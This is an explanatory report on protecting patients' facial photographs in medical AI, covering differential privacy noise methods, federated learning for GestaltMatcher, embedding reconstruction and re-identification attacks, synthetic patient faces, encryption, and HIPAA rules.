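Software can add random noise to a photograph on the patient's phone before the hospital receives it. Enough noise to hide most information about the patient's identity also leaves the photograph of little use for diagnosis. Researchers have therefore tried weaker privacy guarantees that cover only a few pixels or a few features of the face. These leave more detail, often enough for a trained network to identify the person.

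### Randomising data before anyone collects it

When a hospital trains a model with differential privacy, it still holds the original photographs. Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the hospital with them. Each patient's device runs a random program *M* on the patient's data and sends only the result. The program satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two possible inputs *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of results,

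Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*].

The formula resembles the one for training, where the two inputs are datasets that differ by one record. Here the two inputs can be completely different, so if they are photographs, any two faces must give similar results.

The simplest method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Suppose a clinic asks patients whether they have a drooping eyelid. Each patient's phone sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. No single answer is reliable, but the clinic knows how often answers are false and can correct the total. If 41% of a large group answer yes, about 30% have a drooping lid.

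This guarantee also limits diagnosis, which needs a reliable answer about one person. A healthy face and a diseased face are two possible inputs, so they too must give similar results. The formula therefore implies that no doctor or model can diagnose from the results with an AUROC above e^ε/(e^ε + 1), however the software adds the noise. This limit is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3.

### How much noise a whole face needs

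Adding noise to pixels gives much worse results than that ceiling. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces positive and negative numbers whose average size equals a chosen scale. To satisfy ε-differential privacy, that scale must be the largest possible total difference between two inputs, divided by ε.

A 112 × 112 greyscale image, a common size for face recognition, has 12,544 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Two images can differ by 255 at every pixel, so the largest total difference is 255 × 12,544, or about 3.2 million. At ε = 1, the software adds noise with a scale of 3.2 million to every pixel. The noise has to be scaled to the total difference because an attacker can combine small clues from all the pixels.

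If the software then limits the values to the range from 0 to 255, nearly every pixel becomes pure black or pure white at random. A pixel that was originally white comes out white about 50% of the time, and one that was originally black comes out white about 49.996% of the time. Colour makes this worse because each pixel has three values, which triples the noise scale.

### Protecting 16 pixels

Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, made the noise manageable in two ways. The method requires similar results only for pictures that differ in at most *m* pixels. It also turns the picture into a mosaic before adding noise, by averaging the pixels in each cell of *b* by *b*. Changing *m* pixels can then change the cell averages by at most 255*m*/*b*² in total, so the noise needs a scale of

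255*m* / (*b*²ε).

With Fan's default settings of *m* = 16, *b* = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is about 32. The resulting image looks like an ordinary mosaic with a few cells that are too light or too dark.

This guarantee would hide a small mark on the skin, but two people's faces differ in far more than 16 pixels. Suppose two faces of 112 by 112 pixels differ by an average of 30 grey levels in each of the 49 cells. The total difference is 1,470, and dividing by the noise scale of 32 gives an ε of about 46 for telling these two people apart, which is too high to provide any useful protection.

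A hospital could choose a larger *m*. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that a face covering 100 by 100 pixels would need *m* = 10,000. With Fan's other settings, the noise scale would be about 20,000. Even protecting only the area around the eyes would need a scale of 239, almost the whole range from black to white, based on one of Fan's examples where that area is about 120 pixels.

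Fan tested the method on ten photographs of each of 40 people. A network trained on eight protected pictures of each person then tried to name the people in the other two. The last column shows the highest success rate any attack could achieve if ε covered the whole face.

| ε | People identified | Limit if ε covered the whole face |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 18.75% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.75% | 4.1% |
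| 1 | 77.5% | 6.5% |

Guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time, and a similar attack on ordinary mosaics had succeeded 96.25% of the time. The noise therefore helps, but the protection comes from the amount of noise and cannot be determined from ε alone. The attack nearly failed at ε = 0.1, where the noise scale is 159.

The result, like an ordinary mosaic, is of little use to an eye clinic because the edge of a drooping lid disappears before the software adds any noise. Smaller cells keep more detail but need more noise. With cells of 4 by 4 pixels, the noise scale rises from 32 to 510. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) varies the cell size and the noise across the picture to preserve human outlines, but a clinic cannot measure an eyelid from an outline.

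Reilly and Fan, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, tested the method on pictures of eyes. Gaze-estimation software was off by 4 to 6 degrees on the noisy mosaics, an error that could hide a slight misalignment of the eyes. Raising ε to 10 barely helped, because the mosaic had already removed the detail.

### Guarantees that leave part of the picture untouched

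Other methods add noise to only part of the information in a picture. One that Reilly and Fan tested splits a face into simple patterns, each with its own strength, and adds noise to the four highest strengths. It satisfies metric privacy, a looser guarantee that replaces ε with ε times the distance between two inputs, so only similar pictures must give similar results. A trained network identified 58% of the faces at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 10. The extra noise at ε = 0.1 probably made so little difference because the method publishes the patterns themselves unchanged.

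Another method, Snow, replaces a random share of the pixels with grey. Its formal guarantee has ε = 0 and a δ equal to the share of pixels left unchanged. At δ = 0.5, half the original pixels remain visible, and Reilly and Fan's network identified 75% of the faces. δ is supposed to be small enough to make such failures rare, and 0.5 is too large to do that.

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (*Fantômas*, 2022) trained a network to undo 15 ways of altering faces, then ran ordinary face recognisers on the results. The network at least partly reversed 11 of them and restored Snow's pictures almost perfectly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network could fill in the ones Snow had turned grey. Todt and colleagues point out that Snow's proof concerns pictures that differ in one pixel, while an attacker wants to tell apart pictures of different people. They had adapted some of the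 methods from greyscale to colour, which may have weakened the protection, but this would not explain why Snow failed.

### Flipping the bits of each pixel

Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, apply randomised response to the binary digits that store a picture. A colour pixel has 24 of these bits, eight for brightness and eight for each of two colour values. The software works in three steps:

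1. It removes the broad shapes and shading, which people rely on to recognise a face, and keeps the fine detail.
2. It divides ε among the 24 bits and gives the largest share to the bits that matter most, especially those for brightness.
3. It flips each bit at random, less often if the bit has a larger share of ε, and puts the picture back together.

The method guarantees that two possible values of one pixel will give similar results. The guarantee for a whole face is far weaker, because the privacy losses from separate pixels add up. At the default ε of 20 per pixel, the total for a face of 112 by 112 pixels could reach 250,880. Even for a single pixel, ε = 20 would let an attacker become almost certain of its value.

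Cao and colleagues trained a face recogniser on protected photographs and tested it on pairs of photographs, where random guessing is right half the time. The middle column follows from their formula for dividing ε.

| ε per pixel | Chance of keeping the most important brightness bit | Recogniser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52.9% |
| 5.2 | 69% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 96% | 99.75% |
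| No protection | 100% | 99.77% |

Cao and colleagues want a company to be able to check a customer's identity without seeing the customer's face, so they count high accuracy as a success. The same result is a failure for a hospital that wants to hide who the patient is, because an adaptive attacker could train a similar recogniser to identify the patient.

Cao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a protected picture to an ordinary photograph. On the same collection of faces, the attacker was right only about 54.5% of the time. But their own recogniser is much better at matching faces, so this result reflects their choice of attacker more than the strength of the protection. Their other attacks tried to rebuild the original face and mostly failed, which suggests that the method hides a person's appearance better than their identity.

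They also tried the method on chest radiographs. A diagnostic model's accuracy was 76.6% at ε = 1 and rose above 90% at larger values of ε. Large signs of disease can survive the noise because the software changes each pixel independently, so the errors partly cancel out over a wide area. The features that identify a face survive for the same reason. A thin lid margin covers few pixels, so it would probably disappear with less noise. A doctor could not examine the protected images because the first step removes most of the shading and colour.

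### Randomising features of the face

Zhang, Wang and Ji (2024), in *SemDP*, argue that privacy protection should apply to what a picture reveals rather than to its pixels, because that is what people care about. Their method applies randomised response to labels that describe the face, and an image generator then redraws the face to fit the randomised labels. They used five yes-or-no labels from a public collection of celebrity photographs: fringe, blond hair, male, pale skin and young.

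The two possible values of a label are the inputs that must give similar results. The software leaves each label unchanged with a probability of 60% to 90%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.41 to 2.2 per label, or 2 to 11 for all five labels together.

These values cover the list of labels but not the finished picture. The generator redraws the face using both the labels and a compressed version of the original photograph, and the software adds no noise to the compressed version. Training rewards the generator for rebuilding the original from this version when the labels stay the same. The new picture can therefore keep the patient's features, and perhaps signs of the true labels.

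Zhang and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.74 to the original images, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.15 for Fan's method. They present this as better image quality, but it also suggests that much of the face is unchanged. Their privacy tests measured how well a classifier could infer the original labels, but not whether a face recogniser could identify the person.

The new faces usually matched the randomised labels. The classifier's accuracy for blond hair averaged about 81%, with a slight drop at stricter privacy budgets. In a clinic, faces altered this way could cause mistakes, because pale skin can be a sign of illness and doctors take a patient's age and sex into account. A medical version would have to leave such labels unrandomised, so the privacy guarantee would not cover them.

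### Noise compared with ROFI

Tian and colleagues compared ROFI, their system that changes the face but restores the signs of eye disease, with two methods that add noise. One was Fan's method, and the other adds noise to the features a neural network extracts from the face, then generates a new picture from them. They adjusted the noise until a face recogniser identified about 3% of patients, close to the rate for ROFI, and tested how well a model could diagnose eye disease from the resulting images.

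| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ROFI | 0.91 |
| Noise on features | 0.77 |
| Noise on pixels | 0.62 |

In a second comparison, they adjusted the feature noise until a membership inference attack did no better against it than against ROFI. The AUROC with feature noise then fell to 0.61.

The first comparison is a reasonable guide for a clinic concerned only about ordinary face recognisers. ROFI preserves the signs of disease, while the noise alters healthy and diseased areas alike. But as in the test with mosaics, the diagnostic model had learned from unaltered pictures, so training it on noisy ones might have narrowed the gap.

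The comparison does not show that the methods protect privacy equally well. An adaptive attacker might identify far more than 3% of patients from either kind of picture. Fan tested how well a trained network can read noisy mosaics, but nobody has published a similar test of ROFI. Differential privacy could have limited both kinds of attacker, but Tian and colleagues set the noise according to the recogniser's success rate instead of choosing an ε for the whole face.

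Both sides would look worse in a comparison based on that guarantee. ROFI has no ε. Noise that protected the whole face at ε = 1 would limit the AUROC to at most 0.73, and Laplace noise on the pixels would reduce the model's performance to near chance.

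## Is it safer to share embeddings, models or synthetic patients than photographs?

A hospital can keep its photographs and instead share embeddings, a trained model or synthetic pictures of patients who do not exist, all made from the originals. The recipient never receives the original photographs, but none of these alternatives is anonymous by default. Software can often match an embedding to another picture of the same person, or turn it back into a recognisable face. Hospitals that train a model together can hide their separate contributions, but the finished model may still reveal who was in the training data. Synthetic faces can avoid copying real patients, but only careful testing shows whether they do. Patients with rare genetic syndromes are especially hard to protect because diagnosis relies on the whole face and a syndrome may have only a handful of known patients.

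### Diagnosis by finding similar faces

GestaltMatcher, the tool for genetic syndromes, compares new patients with diagnosed ones. Its developers train a network to tell apart the syndromes for which they have at least seven images. They then remove the last layer, which names the syndrome, and keep the embedding that the network computes just before it. When a doctor submits a photograph, the software computes its embedding, finds the nearest ones in a reference collection of diagnosed patients, and suggests those patients' syndromes.

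The software can suggest a syndrome if the collection includes just one patient diagnosed with it, even if the network was not trained on that syndrome. It can also find undiagnosed patients who look alike and may share an unknown disease. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes a recent use, in which researchers compared the faces of 11 people who had a newly described syndrome with those of 90 people who had a related one. Their version of GestaltMatcher computed twelve embeddings of 512 numbers for each photograph.

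This design limits what a hospital can achieve by sharing only a model, because GestaltMatcher's information about the rarest syndromes is in the reference collection, not in the network. To help diagnose a syndrome with three known patients, a hospital has to share some data about each of them.

### Training one model in several hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a network together without pooling their photographs. It repeats four steps:

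1. Every hospital starts with the same network.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own photographs for a set number of passes.
3. The hospitals send their changed copies to a central server.
4. The server averages the copies, number by number, and sends the result back for the next round.

Ünal, Baykara and colleagues (2025) built a federated version of GestaltMatcher in *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images*. They divided an existing collection of patient photographs among 4, 8 or 16 simulated hospitals, all running on one computer. The table shows the results for eight hospitals that averaged their networks after every pass. A syndrome counts as "rare" here if the collection had fewer than seven images of it.

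| Patient's syndrome | Syndromes in the reference collection | Correct syndrome ranked first | Correct syndrome in the first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 50.2% | 88.0% |
| Common | Common and rare | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| Rare | Rare | 37.3% | 74.7% |
| Rare | Common and rare | 23.6% | 57.6% |

Ünal and colleagues report that the federated version kept at least 90% of the performance of a network trained on all the photographs in one place. The low figures in the last row are mostly due to a shortage of cases, since the centralised network also did poorly there.

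The 90% figure seems to apply only when hospitals average their networks often. When they averaged once, after 50 passes, the share of common syndromes ranked first fell from 50.2% to 37.4%, about three-quarters of its previous value. The researchers also gave each hospital a completely different set of syndromes, because some inherited syndromes are concentrated in particular populations. This mattered less, and the share was still 48.1%. But real hospitals also differ in their cameras, lighting and diagnostic habits, which this simulation could not reproduce.

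### What an update can reveal

The photographs stay at the hospitals, but each changed network contains traces of them. Simulations by Ziller and colleagues showed that a malicious server can sometimes use these traces to reconstruct the pictures.

Each hospital in the federated GestaltMatcher trains its network on all its photographs at least once before sending it. This mixes the traces of the photographs in the network, which probably makes any one of them harder to recover. The mixing may give less protection at a clinic for rare diseases, which may have only twenty photographs. Ünal and colleagues name the possible attacks but don't test how well they would work, and rely on masks to hide the networks from the server.

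The masks are random numbers that the hospitals generate from a shared secret. Suppose one of the network's numbers is 0.2 at hospital A, 0.5 at B and 0.8 at C, so the true average is 0.5. The masks are 7, −4 and 12. A adds 7 and sends 7.2. B adds −4 and sends −3.5. C adds 12, subtracts the other two masks, which total 3, and sends 9.8. The server calculates an average of 4.5. The hospitals know that the last mask added 12 ÷ 3 = 4 to this average, so they subtract 4 and get 0.5. The server never receives the true average or any hospital's own number.

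However, every hospital can generate all the masks, so a hospital that intercepted the others' messages could unmask their networks. It could also give the secret to the server. Ünal and colleagues assume that the hospitals encrypt their connections, follow the procedure and do not collude with anyone. These assumptions may be reasonable for a few large university hospitals, but they become less reasonable as more hospitals join.

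The masks also don't limit what hospitals can learn from the finished network, which each hospital receives in full. A curious employee could try membership inference with a neighbour's photograph and, if it worked, would learn that the neighbour has a genetic syndrome. Training with DP-SGD would limit this risk, but the noise would tend to make the network worse at recognising the syndromes with the fewest patients.

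### Comparing patients without showing their embeddings

Once the hospitals have a common network, they need to compare a new patient with diagnosed patients elsewhere. They could do this by sending each other embeddings, but Ünal and colleagues found that a hospital could turn these back into faces. The researchers trained a small network on patients' photographs and embeddings, then used it to rebuild other patients' faces from their embeddings alone. Some of the rebuilt faces looked very much like the originals. Others were poor but showed features unusual enough to identify the patient. The researchers judged this by eye and did not measure how often face recognition software would match the rebuilt faces to the patients.

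The federated version therefore masks the embeddings too. Each hospital multiplies them by large tables of random numbers, chosen so that the masks cancel when the server combines data from two patients. In the same way, someone could hide the numbers 3 and 4 by sending 3 × 7 and 4 ÷ 7, and the recipient could still work out that their product is 12. The server obtains the product of every pair of embeddings and calculates the distance between patients *p* and *q* as

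1 − *G*(*p*, *q*) / √(*G*(*p*, *p*) × *G*(*q*, *q*)),

where *G* is the product of the two embeddings: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. The server then sends the hospital an answer, such as the syndrome of the nearest patient.

Whoever runs the server can still see how similar every patient is to every other, which hospital each patient attends and, because the hospitals send diagnoses unmasked, which syndrome each one has. Ünal and colleagues do not treat the diagnoses as private. But if a syndrome has only five known patients in a country, a relative or a local journalist may be able to identify a patient from the diagnosis and the name of the hospital.

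The products can also reveal the embeddings. If the server obtained the true embeddings of 512 patients from one hospital, it would have 512 equations with 512 unknowns for any other patient, which a computer can usually solve in a moment. The server would not need to remove any masks, because it would be using the results the system is designed to give it. Ünal and colleagues' statement that the server can infer nothing about the embeddings therefore holds only if no hospital helps the server.

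Another hospital would learn less, but an employee there could misuse the search by submitting a neighbour's photograph from social media. If the neighbour were in the reference collection, her own record would probably be the nearest match, and the search would return her recorded diagnosis. Otherwise, it would return a guess based on her appearance. The employee could not easily tell these cases apart unless the server reported how close the match was, so the server should not give exact distances.

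### From an embedding to a portrait

Ünal and colleagues made little effort to improve their attack. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) demonstrates a more determined attack, which reconstructs faces from face recognition embeddings. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can run the recogniser that produced it, but does not need to know how the recogniser works.

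The attack uses a free diffusion model that draws a portrait from an embedding. This model accepts embeddings from only one recogniser, so the attacker first has to convert the stolen one. To do this, the attacker runs public photographs through both that recogniser and the one that produced the stolen embedding, then trains a small network to convert one kind of embedding into the other. In the researchers' tests, each pass through the training pictures took about three hours on one graphics card, and drawing a face after training took less than three seconds.

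Han and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the translation network's training data. They then checked whether four other recognisers accepted the portraits as the right person, at a false accept rate of 1%.

| Source of the embedding | Portraits accepted, average of four recognisers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, without translation | 7.5% |
| The same recogniser, with translation | 83.7% |
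| Four recognisers designed to protect privacy | 67.6% to 84.4% |
| Small, low-resolution photographs, ordinary recogniser | 63.3% |

The recognisers designed for privacy scramble or remove parts of the picture before computing the embedding. That hides the picture from an onlooker, but the embedding still has to identify the person, so an attacker can use it to draw the face. Deleting part of the embedding did not stop the attack either. One recogniser still accepted about a third of the portraits drawn from less than 30% of the embedding's numbers.

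Some systems scramble the embedding. Han and colleagues tested three methods of doing this. Three of the four recognisers accepted at most about 16% of the portraits made from embeddings scrambled with PolyProtect or SlerpFace. The fourth, a small recogniser of the kind used on phones, accepted about half the portraits made from PolyProtect embeddings and nearly four-fifths of those from SlerpFace. MLP-Hash gave little protection, but the researchers used the same secret setting for everybody, and the method is meant to use a different one for each person.

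Scrambling each person's embedding with a different secret works when a phone checks its owner's face, because the phone only compares the owner with herself. It would not work for GestaltMatcher, which compares different patients, because the distances between their embeddings would be meaningless.

The acceptance rates do not show how often an attacker could name a patient, because at a false accept rate of 1%, a search through many people would return many false matches. The embeddings came from networks trained to recognise people, while GestaltMatcher's network learns to recognise syndromes and may keep less information about identity. A diffusion model trained on public portraits might also give a patient with a rare syndrome a more typical face.

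But an attacker may not need a portrait to identify a patient. Anyone with GestaltMatcher's network could run it on named photographs from social media and look for the closest match to the stolen embedding. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on patients with genetic syndromes, but researchers have tried an equivalent attack with brain scans.

### Matching embeddings of the same patient

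In their study of brain scans, Bajar and colleagues assumed that a hospital had published embeddings without names, and that an attacker had the free network that produced them and other scans of some of the patients. They tested five networks on two collections of scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers. In one collection, 150 people had two to five scans each, at least a year apart. In the other, 69 people had up to 12 scans each within two years. The last column of the table shows how well the embeddings revealed a person's sex.

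| Network and what it learned from | Rank-1 rate, 150 people | Rank-1 rate, 69 people | Balanced accuracy for sex, 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL (brain scans, with anatomical measurements) | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% |
| DINO-ViT (everyday photographs) | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR (brain scans) | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL (brain scans) | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% |
| SAM-Med3D (outlining organs in medical scans) | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
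| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% |

None of these networks was trained to recognise people, and DINO-ViT was not even trained on medical images. An embedding is useful because it keeps stable features of whatever the picture shows, and those features also tend to distinguish one person from another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that embeddings are anonymous just because the network's developers never intended it to identify anyone.

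The table also shows why one privacy test is not enough. SAM-Med3D was the hardest to use for matching people, but it revealed their sex better than AnatCL, the easiest to use for matching. Under the draft European guidelines, revealing patients' sex could count against the "no inference" criterion if the hospital had meant to withhold it.

The 99.4% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The collection was small, each person had several other scans to match, and every search had a correct match. When Bajar and colleagues kept only two to five scans per person, SAM-Med3D's rate fell from 77.5% to 59.1%, though AnatCL's stayed at 99.0%. They had already removed repeat scans from the same visit. This matters because critics of an earlier study of other medical images attributed its matches to nearly identical pictures.

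Named photographs are much easier to find than named brain scans, so a hospital should treat a collection of face embeddings much like a collection of photographs. Embeddings do stop a colleague from recognising a patient at a glance, but a doctor cannot look at one to check a diagnosis. When developers replace the network, someone also has to compute new embeddings from the original photographs.

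### Synthetic patients with eye disease

A synthetic face doesn't have to belong to a real person, and doctors can still look at it. But the software that generates it was trained on real patients' faces and may reproduce them. Tian, Wang and Zhai (2024) encountered this problem in *Medical Manifestation-Aware De-Identification* when they made MeMa, a public collection of 42,307 synthetic faces with eye disease.

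Researchers labelled 39,323 photographs of 12,467 patients at a Shanghai eye clinic by diagnosis, then used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. When they asked the adapted generator only for a face with a given disease, face recognisers traced an average of 71.8% of the results to real patients in the training set.

To reduce the copying, the researchers mixed features from public portraits into each new face. They varied the strength of the mixing and chose portraits to match the ages and sexes of the clinic's patients. The share of new faces traced to real patients fell to 1.27%. The researchers then deleted faces that were still too close to a real patient, and doctors removed pictures that showed signs of disease poorly and labelled the rest.

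A rate of 1.27% would mean about 540 faces in a collection of this size, so the final deletion step is important. However, it can remove only the resemblances that the recogniser detects, and another recogniser or a relative may notice others. Some of the 1.27% may be chance resemblances, though, because any new face is likely to look like somebody among 12,467 people. To find out how many, the researchers could have counted how often real patients from outside the training set matched someone in it.

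Mixing in a stranger's features suits eye disease, which affects a small part of the face. It would be much riskier for a genetic syndrome, because a healthy stranger's features would dilute the signs a doctor needs.

### Synthetic patients with genetic syndromes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made synthetic faces for 50 rare diseases without mixing in strangers' faces. Their toolkit, *FaceKit*, includes an image generator trained on 4,559 photographs from the GestaltMatcher collection. A user chooses a disease, and the generator draws a new face with that disease's features. The toolkit also takes 120 measurements of a face, such as the distance between the eyes relative to the width of the face.

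Testing such a generator for copying is difficult because children with the same syndrome often look alike. A synthetic face may resemble a patient in the training set only because both show the syndrome. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing synthetic faces with real patients whom the generator had never seen:

1. They set aside 957 photographs of 661 patients and trained a separate generator on the other 3,602 photographs, which showed 2,547 patients.
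2. They drew 4,785 synthetic faces, five for each photograph they had set aside.
3. For every synthetic face and every photograph set aside, they found the closest training photograph of the same disease.
4. They chose a distance that would flag a fixed share of the unseen patients as suspiciously close, and counted how many synthetic faces fell within it.

They did this with three face recognisers, and again with a measure of general visual similarity that responds to lighting and texture.

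| Unseen real patients flagged | Synthetic faces flagged by the recognisers | Synthetic faces flagged by visual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13–0.17% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.8–3.4% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 12.7–16.0% | 26.4% |

With all three recognisers, a synthetic face was less likely than the face of another real patient with the same disease to closely resemble a training patient. The synthetic faces did look more like the training photographs in lighting and texture, but this is probably harmless because the visual measure could barely distinguish two pictures of one patient from pictures of two different patients.

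This is much better evidence than MeMa's single percentage, but it describes the generator as a whole and does not show that every picture is safe. At the strictest setting, each recogniser flagged six to eight synthetic faces, and one of those could be a near copy. Anyone with the generator can also produce as many faces as they like, and at the same rate, 100,000 pictures would include about 150 close matches. If one of them resembled an attacker's neighbour, that would still be only weak evidence that the neighbour was in the training set, because unseen patients match more often than synthetic ones.

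The public generator is also different from the one that passed the test. Chen and colleagues trained it on all the photographs, which left no unseen patients from the collection for comparison. It probably behaves in much the same way, but they did not measure this. They also could not rule out more copying in the four smallest groups, which had only 13 to 19 training patients each. In these groups, the estimated chance that a synthetic face was closer to the training photographs than an unseen patient was came to 62% with one recogniser, where 50% would mean no copying, but the uncertainty range included 50%.

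### Why the rarest syndromes are hardest to imitate

A synthetic patient is useful only if the face shows the right disease. For each disease, Chen and colleagues calculated how much each relevant measurement differed from its value in the other diseases, first in real faces and then in synthetic ones. They correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the disease's features ranked in the same order in synthetic faces as in real ones.

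| Training patients with the disease | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0.835 |
| 60–99 | 0.945 |
| 20–29 | 0.771 |
| 13–19 | 0.604 |

The generator probably had too few examples of the rarest diseases to learn which facial features patients with each disease share. Chance could also explain part of the decline, because the average of so few real faces is uncertain, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect generator. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The drop between the two largest groups also suggests that the number of patients is not the only influence.

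Some of the errors could mislead a doctor. In real faces, the slant of the eyes clearly distinguished Au-Kline syndrome from the other diseases, but in the synthetic faces the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction. Most errors of this kind involved features that barely distinguished the disease even in real faces. The synthetic faces also varied slightly less than real ones, especially around the eyes, nose and mouth, so a model trained on them might learn too narrow a range of features for the disease.

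The comparison used the photographs that the generator had learned from, so a generator that copied them would have scored very well. High fidelity is reassuring only if a separate test rules out copying. Chen and colleagues also measured only the shape of the face and did not train a diagnostic model on the synthetic pictures. They advise comparing a small group's synthetic faces with its real photographs before using the synthetic ones instead, and this check requires access to the real photographs.

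## What does encryption protect, and what does computing on encrypted data cost?

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a secret key. It can protect a patient's photograph while it is stored on a disk or sent across a network, and it doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy because the decrypted file is identical to the original. The protection ends when someone decrypts the photograph to look at it or run a model on it. Newer methods let a company run its model on a photograph it cannot see. They need more computing time, more data traffic or more trust in the hardware, and none of them limits what the diagnosis reveals about the patient.

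### Scrambling a file and guarding the key

A computer stores a photograph as bits. Encryption software can use the key to generate a long stream of random-looking bits, then flip every bit of the photograph that lines up with a 1 in the stream. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 180, which is 10110100 in binary, and the next eight bits of the stream are 01101110. The encrypted pixel is then 11011010, or 218. Flipping the same bits again restores 180. The most common cipher, AES, can work this way. With a 256-bit key there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try.

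Encryption at rest protects stored files, for example on a stolen laptop or backup disk. Encryption in transit protects files as they travel over a network. The sending and receiving computers first agree on a key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can see but not use, then encrypt the file with a cipher such as AES. Future computers are more likely to break the key agreement than the cipher, which relies on different mathematics.

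If a hospital keeps the key next to the files, a thief can take both. It is safer to encrypt each file with its own key, then encrypt those keys with a master key that stays inside a separate tamper-resistant device. When a doctor opens a photograph, the hospital's software checks the doctor's login and permissions, then has the device decrypt that photograph's key. The hospital can record every request and block suspicious ones, such as 5,000 photographs in an hour. It can also destroy a file key, which makes every encrypted copy of that photograph unreadable, including old backups. But if the hospital loses the master key, it can no longer open any of the photographs. ROFI's key needs the same care because someone could use it to restore patients' faces.

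None of this stops a doctor with permission to open a photograph from copying it off the screen.

### The theft of cancer patients' photographs

On 6 February 2023, Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, discovered ransomware on part of its computer systems. A gang called BlackCat had broken into a system that held images for radiation treatment, according to WHYY's *Patients at center of data breach case win $65M settlement*. When the hospital group refused to pay a ransom, the gang posted the pictures online. The Record's *Hospital system to pay $65 million for dark web data leak* reports that the pictures showed 600 cancer patients nude and that the gang obtained data on at least 134,000 people. The patients' lawyer told WHYY that most of the $65 million settlement would go to people, mainly women, who appeared topless with their faces showing and their names in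 the files. CNN (2024) reported that the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

Encrypting the disks would probably not have prevented this. A server unlocks an encrypted disk when it starts, then decrypts files for any program or user with permission to read them. An intruder who takes over an account with that permission gets readable photographs. Disk encryption helps mainly when someone takes the disk or copies it while it is locked.

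Separate file keys could have helped more, because an intruder who copied the stored files without getting into the clinicians' software would have had nothing readable to publish. Someone who controlled a clinician's account could still have opened photographs, but a limit on requests might have reduced the number from hundreds to a few dozen. Encryption does not stop ransomware from locking the hospital out of its files, since the gang can encrypt them a second time, so the hospital needs backups to restore them.

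The hospital group could also have reduced the harm by putting less identifying information in each file. Replacing the name with a code would have made the pictures harder to search, although anyone could still have run face recognition on them. If the clinic needed the face only to confirm the patient's identity, it could have kept a separate portrait and left the face out of the treatment photographs.

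### What US law requires

HIPAA's 2003 Security Rule makes encryption an "addressable" measure, which means a hospital must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate for its systems. If it decides against encryption, it must record why and use an equivalent safeguard where that is reasonable. The US health department says many organisations have misread "addressable" as optional. The IAPP, a privacy association, considers a hospital's decision not to encrypt effectively impossible to review under the present wording.

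Another HIPAA rule gives hospitals a stronger incentive to encrypt. If a thief takes patient data encrypted to the standard in federal guidance, but does not get the key, the hospital does not have to notify the patients.

In January 2025 the department proposed making encryption compulsory with limited exceptions. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the proposal would also abolish the "addressable" category and require a second proof of identity at login, and it drew nearly 5,000 comments. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the department moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) notes that the proposal is now listed as a long-term action, and Clark Hill thinks the department may be considering a narrower version. The old duty therefore still applies. The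 department did finalise a HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, but it concerns patients' access to their records and the sharing of information for care (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*).

The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), written for companies that make electronic health records, objects that they would not know which standards to follow. But a rule that named one cipher would become a liability if somebody broke that cipher.

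### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. A hospital encrypts a photograph with its own key and sends it to a company. The company runs its model on the encrypted photograph and returns an encrypted diagnosis, which only the hospital can decrypt.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 7, and keep only the last three digits of every result. To encrypt a number *m*, pick a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and send the pair

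(*a*, 7*a* + 100*m* + *e*).

To encrypt 2, the hospital uses *a* = 123 and *e* = 3. The second number is 7 × 123 + 2 × 100 + 3 = 1,064, and keeping the last three digits gives the pair (123, 064). To encrypt 3, it uses *a* = 456 and *e* = −2, which gives (456, 490). The company adds the pairs and gets (579, 554). To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 7 × 579 = 4,053 from 554, which gives −3,499. It adds 4,000 to get back to a three-digit number, 501. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 5, which is 2 + 3.

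The company can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows. Tripling the first pair gives (369, 192), which decrypts to 609, or 6 after rounding. But the error has grown from 3 to 9. Once it passes 50, rounding gives the wrong answer.

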